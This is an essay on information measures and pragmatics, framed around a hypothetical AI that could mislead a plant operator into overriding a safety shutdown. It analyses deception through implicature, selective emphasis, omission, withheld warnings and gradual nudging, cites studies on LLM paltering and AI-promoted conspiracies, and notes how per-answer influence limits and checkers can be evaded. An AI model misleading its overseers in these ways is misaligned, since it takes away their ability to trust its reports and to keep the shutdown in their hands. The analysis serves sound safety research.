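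These categories are too coarse to describe what the operator could work out alone. Given enough time, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, including breaking RSA. The operator's limit is the few minutes before the shutdown, which Xu's set V and Finzi's time limit represent more directly.

Limited understanding doesn't reliably limit a message's influence, because a reader can misunderstand a message without knowing it and still act on it. In Weinberger's example, a finite-state machine sorts messages into two groups and acts on one group. The action is wrong for some messages in that group, those with a pattern repeated a prime number of times, but the machine can't recognize prime numbers, so it acts anyway. A stronger machine would make better decisions, but the weaker machine's behavior changes just as much. Similarly, an operator who can't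 follow the AI's reasoning might ignore it, or might trust it and override the shutdown.

Weinberger also proves that no general procedure can calculate a message's pragmatic information for every reader. If the reader is a Turing machine and the decision depends on whether it will ever finish processing the message, the calculation would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do. This limit matters less for readers with deadlines. If a software agent must respond within a minute, one can run a copy of it for a minute and see what it does, though the operator can't be copied and tested this way.

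### Listings that machines can read

The same text can affect people and machines differently. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied usable information to examine whether product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, had changed in ways that would influence AI shopping agents but not people.

The researchers had over six million listings, about one million from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and five million from after. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read the title and description of each listing in samples of these and either select the item or pass on it, with instructions to be very selective. They then trained two versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these choices, one with the text and one without it. The usable information in a listing is the penalty for the version without the text minus the penalty for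 the version with it. If the version without the text gives the actual choice a probability of 0.5 and the version with the text gives it 0.9, the listing has 0.85 bits. If the text misleads the model and the probability drops to 0.25, the listing has −1 bit. A single listing can have a negative value even though the average over the data can't, at least with the best possible predictors.

Frey and Ethayarajh balanced the data so that half the listings in each period were selections, which set the maximum average at 1 bit. Listings from before ChatGPT averaged 0.645 bits and later ones averaged 0.788 bits. The rise of 0.143 bits is about 40 percent of the 0.355 bits between the earlier average and the maximum.

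They tested several other explanations. The typical listing had doubled in length, but the rise was still 0.122 bits after they controlled for length, price, ratings and reviews. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings raised usable information by only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished prose alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. Drug descriptions, which follow regulated templates, showed no clear change. The timing also fits, since usable information was flat from 2019 until ChatGPT's release, jumped in early 2023, declined, and rose again around the time ChatGPT gained the ability to search live listings.

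For comparison, people read old and new listings, made their own choices, and estimated how well someone else could predict those choices from the listing. The difference in human-usable information, new minus old, was −0.015 bits (95 percent confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). This suggests little or no change for people, but the human figure relies on their own estimates, whereas the machine figure comes from trained predictors.

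Frey and Ethayarajh used GPT-5-mini rather than observing shopping agents at work, and they had the same 2026 version judge listings from every year. They also didn't observe what sellers intended. Sellers may have written for AI agents, copied successful competitors, or changed their listings for some other reason. Frey and Ethayarajh say their observational study can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change. The study compares listings as they stood in November 2025, so it leaves out old listings that had disappeared by then.

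More usable information means that GPT-5-mini's choices became easier to predict from the text, not that it chose more items. Before the balancing, it selected roughly 16 percent of the older listings and 5 percent of the newer ones. Words such as "junk" made its choices more predictable by making rejection clearer. The balancing removed the change in the selection rate, so the 0.143 bits don't reflect that change.

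An answer can influence the operator's decision without having any usable information about it. Let Y be whether the operator overrides the shutdown, and suppose the operator overrides after 90 percent of "yes" answers and almost never after "no". If the AI says "yes" half the time, its answer has about 0.75 bits of usable information about the override. If the AI always says "yes", its answer has none, because anyone who knows that the operator overrides nine times in ten can predict just as well without seeing the answer. Yet the operator now overrides in 90 percent of alarms, compared with one in 1,024 when the AI is silent.

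## False and misleading answers

An AI that answers "yes" every time will sometimes be wrong. If it tells the operator that a working sensor is faulty, the operator will probably override the shutdown, just as they would after a true answer. Philosophers disagree about whether a false answer contains any information, and a measure that assigns it none would not count its influence on the operator.

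### Too informative to be true

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures don't depend on truth. "The sensor is faulty" has one bit of inf whether or not the sensor is faulty, because it excludes the same states either way. A contradiction such as "The sensor is faulty and the sensor is working" excludes every state, so it has the maximum cont of 1 and an infinite inf. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), Floridi called this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. By the same measure, "A triangle has four sides" has more content than "The earth has only one moon".

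Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result. They wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". They didn't mean "information" to imply truth, and they considered a false sentence highly informative if it says a lot.

The paradox could matter in practice, because long documents often contradict themselves. If an AI's 300-page report on the plant gives two different temperatures for the same tank at the same moment, no possible state of the plant fits the whole report. The report's cont is 1, the same as for the one-line contradiction about the sensor, though engineers could still use most of the report.

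Shannon's theory avoids the problem by dividing all the probability among outcomes that can occur. Floridi lists three solutions that others had proposed for theories of meaning: give every contradiction the same infinite information value, exclude contradictions from the start, or give them a value of zero. His own theory also gives them zero, but he derives this from the broader claim that false content isn't information.

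### The veridical account

On a veridical account, only true content counts as information. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that information is what can yield knowledge, and that it must be true because knowledge must be. He wrote that false information is not a kind of information "any more than decoy ducks and rubber ducks are kinds of ducks". *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) quotes this comparison but rejects his conclusion. Floridi cites the philosopher of language Paul Grice for the same view as Dretske's, and compares false information to a false policeman, who isn't a policeman.

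This is persuasive as an account of learning. If the sensor is working, an operator who reads "The sensor is faulty" hasn't learned that it is faulty, however convinced they are.

Floridi built a measure on this idea. Suppose the AI reports on six independent yes-or-no facts about the plant, which gives 64 possible states. Each statement gets a discrepancy θ, between −1 and 1, for its distance from the actual state. A complete and correct description has a θ of 0. If a complete description contains errors, θ is minus the share of the facts it gets wrong. If a statement is true but leaves some facts open, θ is the share of the 64 states it allows. The statement's degree of informativeness is

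ι = 1 − θ²

For a description with one error in six, this is 1 − (1/6)² = 35/36, or about 0.97.

| Statement about the six facts | θ | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all six, all correct | 0 | 1 |
| Gives all six, one wrong | −1/6 | 0.97 |
| Gives only one, correct | 32/64 | 0.75 |
| True, but excludes only one state | 63/64 | 0.03 |
| Logical truth | 1 | 0 |
| Contradiction | −1 | 0 |

The formula removes the paradox, since a contradiction now scores zero. But a false description with one error scores higher than a single correct fact. Floridi accepts that a nearly accurate falsehood can be more useful than a vague truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a caterer needs to know how many guests will attend an event, and the correct number is 200. The caterer would rather have the false answer "201 guests" than the true answer "between 100 and 200 guests".

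Floridi therefore distinguishes how informative a statement is from how much information it contains. The quantity of information uses the area under the curve 1 − θ² between 0 and 1, and equals the share of that area that lies beyond the statement's own θ:

ι* = 1 − (3θ − θ³)/2

The single correct fact, with a θ of 1/2, has 0.31 of the maximum quantity. The formula covers only true statements, and on this account a false one, such as "201 guests", contains no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival theories that measure how close a statement is to the whole truth. They also avoid the paradox, but under them a false statement can contain information, sometimes more than its true negation.

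The informativeness formula also seems to penalize small numbers of errors too little. Floridi wanted the first errors to do the most damage, as when someone breaks a friend's trust. But with 1 − θ², the first of six errors lowers the score by 0.03 and the sixth lowers it by 0.31. It also treats all errors alike. A description of the plant that is wrong only about the control-room clock scores 0.97, and so does one that is wrong only about the sensor. An operator who trusted the second description might override the shutdown during a real emergency.

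### Information without truth

The philosopher James Fetzer argued against the truth requirement in 2004. One of his examples was the sentence "There is life elsewhere in the universe", because we may never find out whether it is true. Scarantino and Piccinini agree with Fetzer's conclusion but not with this argument. On a veridical account, whether the sentence is information depends on whether such life exists, not on whether anyone knows.

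Scarantino and Piccinini base their own case on Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning. Spots mean measles because measles causes spots. By convention, three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean that if a distracted driver rings three times in an empty bus. Scarantino and Piccinini argue that each kind of meaning has a matching kind of information, and that neither kind of information requires truth.

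They hold that a signal like spots carries information about an event if it raises the event's probability. A ringing doorbell makes a visitor likely, so it carries information about visitors even when a child has rung the bell and run away. They concede that the ring can't carry the information *that* there is a visitor unless there is one. By this standard, the plant's alarm carries information about danger even when it is false, as long as alarms are more common when there is danger.

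For conventional signals, the debate depends on two further arguments by Floridi, which Scarantino and Piccinini try to answer. One is about grammar. A male policeman is both male and a policeman, but a false policeman isn't both false and a policeman. Floridi thinks "false information" works the same way, so "The earth has two moons" can't be both information and false. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. They think the sentence is both, and expect most people to agree.

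In his other argument, Floridi imagines that someone replaces every true sentence in a chemistry manuscript with its negation. The manuscript seems to have lost its information, but if falsehoods count as information, the total amount hasn't changed. Scarantino and Piccinini answer with a case where someone replaces all the chemistry in a manuscript with an equal amount of true biology. The total again hasn't changed, yet the chemistry is gone. This seems a good reply, since a total doesn't specify which information a text contains or how valuable that information is.

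Scarantino and Piccinini also appeal to how scientists use the word "information". Psychologists study how people come to believe false information, and computers process false data the same way as true data. Some information is neither true nor false, such as "Buckle up", which tells passengers what to do without describing anything. The AI's reply "Approve", which leads to the override, is also neither true nor false. Scarantino and Piccinini note that Floridi applies his theory only to declarative statements, so the theory gives no score to this reply.

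Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. Scarantino and Piccinini object to imposing a truth requirement on every theory of information, but not to having one in a theory of knowledge. *Does semantic information need to be truthful?* proposes a compromise in which false content can be information but can't be informative. Whichever terms one uses, there are two things to measure: how much an answer asserts or changes, and whether it leaves the reader closer to the truth.

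### Signals that move beliefs the wrong way

The philosopher Brian Skyrms included both misinformation and deception in his theory of signaling games. In these games, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and the payoffs to both depend on the state and the action. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote Skyrms's definitions from 2010. A signal contains information about a state if it changes the state's probability. It is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

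These definitions don't require the sender to intend anything. Skyrms wanted them to cover cases such as fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, whose females imitate the mating signals of another genus, lure in its males and eat them. The definitions could also apply to an AI, whether or not it has intentions.

Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's definition of misinformation is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find it empty. The probability that the ball is under each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so you now give a false possibility a higher probability. Skyrms's definition therefore counts what you saw under the third cup as misinformation, even though it only ruled out a place where the ball isn't.

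The definition also allows two pieces of misinformation to add up to an improvement. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and your probabilities for the three cups change as follows:

(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) → (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) → (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)

Each step raises the probability of one of the empty cups, so each counts as misinformation. But after both steps, the correct cup is more probable than it was at the start, and each empty cup is less probable.

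Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. This gives the right result for the cups but an odd one for the fireflies. Once the trick is well established, the signal means that a female of one genus or the other is nearby. It correctly rules out the possibility that neither is there, and it doesn't change the relative odds of a mate and a predator. Fallis and Lewis conclude that it isn't misleading, and therefore isn't deceptive. The male flies toward it anyway and may get eaten, so a signal can make the receiver's beliefs more accurate and still lead to a disastrous action.

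*Propositional content in signalling systems* suggests another way to count such signals as false. It proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest stable arrangement in which different states get different signals. For the firefly, that content would presumably be "a mate is here", which is false when a predator sends the signal.

Whether a sender benefits from misleading a receiver also depends on the baseline. Skyrms uses the payoff the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which a partly misleading strategy gives the sender an average payoff of 8.3, compared with 6 for always revealing the state of the world and 12 for revealing nothing. The sender therefore benefits from misleading the receiver by Skyrms's baseline, but would do better by revealing nothing.

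### Size and accuracy

The log score, a common measure of accuracy, is the logarithm of the probability that a reader gives to the truth. Suppose the sensor is working, and the operator starts out 50 percent sure that it is. A true answer raises that confidence to 95 percent, while a false answer lowers it to 5 percent.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the truth, before and after | 0.5 → 0.95 | 0.5 → 0.05 |
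| Divergence | 0.714 bits | 0.714 bits |
| Change in log score | +0.93 bits | −3.32 bits |

The divergence is the same because both answers take the operator from complete uncertainty to 95 percent confidence in one possibility. The log score differs because it depends on which possibility is true.

The divergence is the improvement in log score that a reader, after seeing an answer, expects it to have made. After either answer, the operator is 95 percent confident of being right. By the operator's own estimate, the answer has therefore improved the log score by 0.93 bits with probability 0.95 and worsened it by 3.32 bits with probability 0.05. The average is 0.714 bits, which equals the divergence. An operator who believes the false answer would estimate a gain of 0.714 bits, but has lost 3.32.

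If an AI's answers always raise the operator's confidence from 50 to 95 percent, they must be right at least 78 percent of the time to improve the operator's average log score. Below that rate, the operator would score better by staying at 50 percent.

Fallis and Lewis don't commit to the log score, since philosophers still disagree about the right measure of accuracy. The main alternative, the Brier score, uses squared errors. In one form, the operator's error starts at 0.25 and becomes 0.0025 after the true answer or 0.9025 after the false one. The false answer still raises the error by more than the true one lowers it, but the loss is limited, whereas the log score can fall without limit as the reader approaches certainty in a falsehood.

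Unlike divergences, changes in the log score also add up over a conversation, which matters when an AI misleads its reader a little at a time. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) models a reader who receives a true signal mixed with random noise, and treats disinformation as a bias in the noise that the reader doesn't know about. A reader who already knows the facts is largely unaffected, although some studies suggest that even well-informed people can be swayed. If a reader doesn't notice the bias, each message may shift their beliefs only slightly, but the shifts accumulate.

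Suppose the sensor is working, the operator starts with even odds that it is, and ten misleading answers each halve those odds. No single answer has a divergence above 0.09 bits, and the ten divergences add up to about 0.24 bits. But by the end the operator gives a probability of about one in a thousand that the sensor is working, and the log score has fallen by 9 bits. A limit on the divergence of each answer, or even on their sum, could therefore miss a large change that happens gradually.

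### Useful, irrelevant and disinformative messages

An inaccurate belief may have no practical consequences. If the AI wrongly reports that the clock is slow, the operator's log score falls, but the operator will probably treat the alarm as before. Weinberger therefore classifies messages by their value to the person making a decision. A message is useful if it leaves that person better off than they would have been without it, irrelevant if it makes no difference, and disinformative if it leaves them worse off. These definitions don't depend on whether the message is true, so a true message can be disinformative, for instance if it misleads by what it implies.

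Weinberger keeps this value separate from the amount of pragmatic information. The formula gives the same amount for a useful message and a disinformative one if they change the decision's probabilities equally. "The sensor is faulty" therefore has the same amount of pragmatic information whether the resulting override prevents a needless shutdown or causes an accident.

He also doubts that anyone can always assign a value. One message might usually lead to good outcomes but have a small chance of causing a terrible one, while another always leads to mildly bad ones. It isn't obvious which is worse. Classifying a message only requires judging whether it is better or worse than silence, though even that could be difficult for an answer about a safety shutdown.

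The total pragmatic information from a set of messages is the sum of the amounts from the useful, irrelevant and disinformative ones. None of these amounts can be negative, so none can exceed the total. Weinberger uses this to show that messages with no pragmatic information can't be useful. The same reasoning implies that a limit on the total also limits disinformation. But the total is an average over messages, weighted by how often each one occurs. A disinformative answer with ten bits of pragmatic information that occurs one time in a thousand adds only 0.01 bits, so a limit meant to prevent rare disasters would have to apply to each answer separately.

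A limit based on the veridical account would fail for a different reason. It would count the false answer "The sensor is faulty" as zero information, so an AI could send any number of such answers without reaching the limit. The account is better suited to grading what readers have learned, once someone has established the facts. A limit on influence has to work before the operator reads the answer, when the people enforcing it may not know whether the sensor is faulty. They could still estimate how much the answer would change the operator's decision, which depends on whether the operator believes it rather than whether it is true.

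## What an answer conveys beyond its literal words

Suppose the operator asks the AI whether the plant's backup sensors also show a dangerous temperature. All of them do, but the AI answers, "Some of the backup sensors show it." The sentence is true, because "some" doesn't rule out "all". The operator will probably conclude that the other backup sensors look normal, decide that the alarm is false, and override the shutdown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Grice coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way without literally saying it.

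### Grice's maxims

Grice thought that people interpret each other on the assumption that both sides are cooperating. His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The course handout *Grice's System* lists the maxims that spell this out:

| Group | What a speaker should do |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more |
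| Quality | Say nothing you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for |
| Relation | Be relevant |
| Manner | Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly |

The operator uses the maxims of quantity and quality to interpret the AI's statement that "some" of the backup sensors showed the dangerous temperature. If the AI knew that all of them did, the operator would need to know that, and saying "all" would take no more words than saying "some". A cooperative AI would therefore have said "all" unless it believed this was false or had no evidence for it. The AI can read every sensor, so it presumably has the evidence, and the operator concludes that some of the sensors don't show the dangerous temperature. The inference fails if the AI isn't cooperative or hasn't checked every sensor.

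A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The AI could add "in fact, all of them do", but it couldn't add "in fact, none of them do", because that contradicts the literal meaning of "some". *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) uses this test to separate what a sentence implies from what it literally means. Because implicatures can be cancelled, they are also easy to deny. After an accident, the AI's developer could truthfully point out that the AI never said any sensor disagreed.

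The same words can imply more or less depending on the question. If the operator had asked whether at least one backup sensor showed the temperature, "some" would have been a complete answer and would hardly have suggested "not all". The implication also depends on the rest of the sentence. In ratings reproduced in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023), people were very likely to take "I like some country music" to mean "not all", but unlikely to draw that conclusion from a remark that it would help people to appreciate some of the things we have here.

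### Relevance theory

*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) explains implicature without maxims. It defines the relevance of an input, such as a sight or a sentence, by what it does for a particular person at a particular time. Other things being equal, relevance rises with the worthwhile changes the input makes to the person's picture of the world and falls with the effort needed to process it. The most important kind of change is a conclusion that follows from the input and the person's background knowledge together, but from neither alone.

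In their example, Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, and she asks her host what is for dinner. The host could truthfully give any of three answers:

- We are serving meat.
- We are serving chicken.
- Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46.

"We are serving chicken" is more relevant than "We are serving meat" because Mary can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than the answer with the arithmetic, though the two are logically equivalent, because Mary doesn't have to work out that 7² − 3 is 46. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures give equivalent answers the same content. By their standard, an AI that put a warning in a form that was harder to work out would still have disclosed everything, but a hurried operator might miss the warning.

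According to Wilson and Sperber, people tend to look for relevance automatically, and a speaker who asks for attention implies that the message is worth the effort. The hearer tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. If a colleague says "I've already written a third of the paper", you conclude they have written only a third, because a larger share would have been more relevant.

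Unlike Grice, Wilson and Sperber don't think communication needs a cooperative principle, because even a selfish or deceptive speaker wants the audience to find the message relevant. Their account fits AI better than Grice's does, since readers can draw conclusions from an AI's answer whether or not the AI is cooperating with them.

Wilson and Sperber also reject the maxim of truthfulness. People describe faces as square and rooms as silent, and nobody notices a violation. People asked for the time often round it to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch. On Wilson and Sperber's view, hearers expect relevance, and they expect truth only as far as relevance requires it. An AI that reports a temperature of 79.6 degrees as 80 has said something literally false, but an operator would rarely be worse off.

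Grice's theory and relevance theory also differ on what a deliberate silence can imply. In Grice's theory, it can imply that the speaker is unable to answer, but not that they are unwilling, because unwillingness would break the cooperation that implicature depends on. In relevance theory, it can imply either, because hearers expect only what the speaker is both able and willing to say.

Finally, Wilson and Sperber argue that hearers need the same kind of inference to work out what a sentence explicitly says. If Mary explains that John hasn't repaid her because "he forgot to go to the bank", the listener has to infer that "bank" means the place that holds his money, and that he would have gone there to withdraw some. If Wilson and Sperber are right, someone has to interpret an ordinary answer before Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure can be applied to it.

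### Calculating an implicature

Wilson and Sperber's theory can compare some messages, but it doesn't assign numbers to them. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. It has three parts, shown here for a message u and a state of the world s:

Literal reader: L₀(s|u) ∝ P(s) if u is true in s, and 0 otherwise

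Speaker: S(u|s) ∝ L₀(s|u)^α

Pragmatic reader: L(s|u) ∝ S(u|s) · P(s)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and P(s) is the reader's prior. The literal reader only rules out states in which the message is false. The speaker favors messages that would make this literal reader more confident of the truth, and α sets how strongly. The pragmatic reader infers from the message the states in which such a speaker would probably have sent it.

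Suppose the operator knows that at least one backup sensor shows the dangerous temperature, and considers "some but not all" and "all" equally likely. The AI can say "some" or "all", and α is 1. A literal reader who reads "some" still gives each state probability 1/2, because the word is true in both, but one who reads "all" becomes certain that all of them do. In the "all" state, the AI therefore says "some" and "all" with probabilities in the ratio 1/2 to 1.

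| True state | Chance the speaker says "some" | Chance the speaker says "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Some but not all | 1 | 0 |
| All | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The two states were equally likely to begin with, so for a pragmatic reader who hears "some", the probability of "not all" is

1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

The operator's beliefs have moved from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4), a divergence of 0.19 bits. The word's literal content is zero relative to what the operator already knew, because the word excludes neither state. With a speaker who chooses more carefully (α = 4), the larger probability rises to 17/18 and the divergence to 0.69 bits.

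The result also depends on what else the reader thinks the speaker could have said. If "some but not all" were an equally easy option, the speaker would say plain "some" a third of the time in either state, so the word wouldn't help the reader tell which state is true. Many versions of the model therefore subtract a penalty for longer or harder expressions, as in the formula in *Are Narrow Focus Exhaustivity Inferences Bayesian Inferences?*. If the penalty cuts the longer phrase's weight to a quarter, the probability of "not all" after "some" is 2/3.

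Correcting the literal measure by adding the implied sentence to the answer before measuring it would overstate the effect, because "not all" has one bit of content here and the operator's beliefs moved by only 0.19 bits. It would also be unclear which sentences to add. Wilson and Sperber distinguish strong implicatures, which a hearer needs to make sense of a message, from weak ones, which the message merely encourages. "That sensor has given trouble before" might suggest that the sensor is faulty now, that someone should replace it, or that the operator can safely ignore it. The operator is partly responsible for whichever conclusion they draw.

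### Truth and usefulness

Speakers in this model care only about giving their listeners accurate beliefs. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also choose their words for the effect on a listener's decision.

Participants played a guide whose tourists pick one mushroom from each patch of three. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its color and its pattern:

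| Color | Value | Pattern | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | +2 | Spotted | +1 |
| Red | 0 | Solid | 0 |
| Blue | −2 | Striped | −1 |

The tourists don't know these values, and the guide can make only one statement about one feature, such as "Spots are +1". With six features and five possible values, there are 30 possible statements. The true statement "Green is +2" is useless if the patch has no green mushrooms, while the false statement "Spots are +2" can steer a tourist toward the best mushroom.

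Sumers and colleagues modeled the guide's choice as a weighted sum:

λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truth

A true statement scores +1 for truth and a false one scores −1. Usefulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist would pick after hearing the statement. A guide with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 only about usefulness.

Suppose a patch has a red spotted mushroom worth 1, a red solid one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. A tourist who hears "Spots are +1" usually picks the spotted one but sometimes makes a worse choice, for an average value of 0.77. The exaggeration "Spots are +2" raises the average to 0.99. It gains 0.21 in usefulness but loses 2 in truth, so it scores higher than the true statement only if λ is above 0.90. These figures use the listener settings from simulations in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*,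 by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021).

In the first experiment, participants chose freely among the 30 statements. In the second, they saw one statement at a time and used a slider to indicate whether they would say it or stay silent. Some were encouraged to focus on truth and some on usefulness. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formal reconstruction of the study, lists the values of λ that best fit their choices:

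| Encouragement | Free choice | Say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Toward truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Toward usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Without encouragement, people cared about both honesty and helpfulness. When the two conflicted, they became more willing to make a false statement the more it would help, as Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) note in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*

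Linglib's claim that these results refute relevance theory seems too strong. It rests on the theory predicting a λ of 1, but Sumers and colleagues define relevance by the payoff from the listener's choice, whereas Wilson and Sperber define it by worthwhile changes in the listener's beliefs and don't count false conclusions as worthwhile. The experiments do show that people value truth even when a falsehood would lead to a better choice.

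The earlier simulations suggest one reason to value it. A simulated speaker that optimized only for the listener's payoff told the truth 36 percent of the time. Its listeners earned an average payoff of 1.28 on their immediate choice, compared with 0.54 for listeners of a truthful speaker. But when they applied what they had heard to other choices, they averaged 0.52, slightly less than the truthful speaker's listeners.

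### Misleading with true sentences

A true statement can also make the listener's choice worse. A guide who truthfully says "Spots are +1" but leaves out that blue is −2 may lead a tourist to pick a blue spotted mushroom, which is worth −1. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which is misleading people with technically true statements through framing, selective emphasis or implicature.

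The order of clauses can mislead in this way. "The technician replaced the sensor and the alarm sounded" suggests that the alarm came from the new sensor. "The alarm sounded and the technician replaced the sensor" suggests that it came from the old one. If "and" has only its logical meaning, the two sentences exclude the same states and have the same content. The reader infers the sequence by assuming that events are reported in order, as the maxim to be orderly requires.

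Emphasis works in a similar way. An AI could write nine sentences about past false alarms and then one about a rising temperature. Even if every sentence is true and the report omits nothing important, an operator who expects the space given to each topic to reflect how much it matters will underrate the temperature rise. Relevance theory also suggests that readers who stop once they have a satisfactory answer may never reach the last sentence.

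Even silence can change beliefs. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and the operator knows that the AI warns about 90 percent of real dangers and never warns without cause. If the AI says nothing, the probability that the alarm is real falls from 10 percent to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 percent

The divergence is about 0.1 bits, even though the message contains no words. An AI that deliberately withheld one warning would give the operator the same reassurance. Silence is therefore not a neutral baseline for a reader who expects the AI to speak up. A guardrail that compares an answer with silence, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would have to specify how the reader interprets the silence.

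Some experimental evidence suggests that mostly accurate statements can mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When they told GPT-4o to argue for the theory and let it lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and an AI fact-checker rated 22.8 percent of the model's claims as false. In a separate study with 818 participants, they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share rated false fell to 5.9 percent, but belief still rose by 4.55 points.

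The accuracy instruction removed roughly two-thirds of the effect, so checking individual claims seems well worthwhile. The instruction also favored the truth, since the model lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory under the same instruction. The remaining 4.55 points can't all be attributed to true statements, because about one claim in 17 was still false. But selection and framing probably account for much of the remaining effect, since most claims were accurate and the conclusion usually wasn't.

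Training may encourage paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback was associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering. Prompting models to reason step by step also increased it. If people reward answers that sound helpful and don't notice what they leave out, training can favor misleading answers even if the model doesn't intend to mislead.

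### What the reader assumes about the AI

Because readers infer what an answer implies from what they think the AI knows and wants, the same answer can imply different things to different readers. The calculation for "some" assumed an AI that knew about every sensor and wanted to inform the operator. Here is how the result changes under other assumptions, if the reader still trusts the AI not to say anything literally false:

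| What the reader assumes about the AI | Probability of "not all" after "some" | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the answer and wants to inform | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| It wants to inform, but there is only an even chance that it has checked every sensor | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| It knows the answer and wants the reader to believe "all" | 1 | 1 |
| It knows the answer and wants the reader to believe "not all" | 0.50 | 0 |

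If an AI that wants the operator to believe "all" answers "some", the operator can infer "not all", because the AI would have said "all" if it were true. An AI that wants the operator to believe "not all" would answer "some" even if "all" were true, so an operator who knew this would learn nothing from the answer about which is true. The danger is that an operator who thinks this AI only wants to inform will take "some" to mean "not all".

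Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, found that assumptions about a speaker's aims can even reverse the effect of evidence. In their experiment, 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each could reveal one. One contestant won if the judge decided the average was above 5 inches, and the other won if the judge decided it was below.

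A 6-inch stick is weak evidence for a high average, but if the contestant who wants a high average chose to show it, the other sticks are probably the same length or shorter. Before judging, participants said which stick they would expect each contestant to show, and about two-thirds expected the strongest evidence. They rated the sticks on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favored the contestant who showed the stick. Weak evidence backfired with the participants who expected the strongest evidence, whose average rating was 34.7. The others averaged 50.1.

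By the same reasoning, an operator who thinks the AI's developer wants to avoid costly shutdowns might take a weak argument for an override as a sign that the alarm is real, while an operator who thinks the AI is neutral might be slightly reassured by the same argument. People have a lifetime of practice judging colleagues and salespeople, but they have much less basis for judging an AI. Its aims may be unclear even to its developer, and it may know far more or far less than its fluent answers suggest.

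An automatic check for misleading implications would face a similar difficulty. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that canceled or weakened it. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognizing what "some" implies and at inferring unstated causes in news articles, but models struggled to do better than chance in natural conversation. In one conversation, a speaker said "We're close to the golf course", which implied that they played golf near home, and later added that the house was taking up their time.

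Models also often identified the implied belief without seeing the conversation, so they may sometimes have succeeded by guessing what is generally plausible rather than by working out what the speaker implied. Newer models may do better, but a checker that relied on general plausibility would be least reliable when the facts are unusual. It might accept "Some of the backup sensors show it" because backup sensors often disagree, even though this time they all show the same dangerous temperature.

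## Change in the reader's beliefs

When the AI said that "some" of the backup sensors showed the dangerous temperature, the word moved the operator's beliefs by 0.19 bits without ruling anything out. That figure is a **Bayesian surprise**, the divergence between a reader's prior and posterior over a set of hypotheses. For an answer a, it is

S(a) = Σ p(h|a) log₂ [p(h|a)/p(h)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h that the reader is considering, such as "the sensor is faulty" and "the sensor is working". The prior is the reader's own, so the same answer might have a high value for a new operator and almost none for one who tested the sensor an hour ago.

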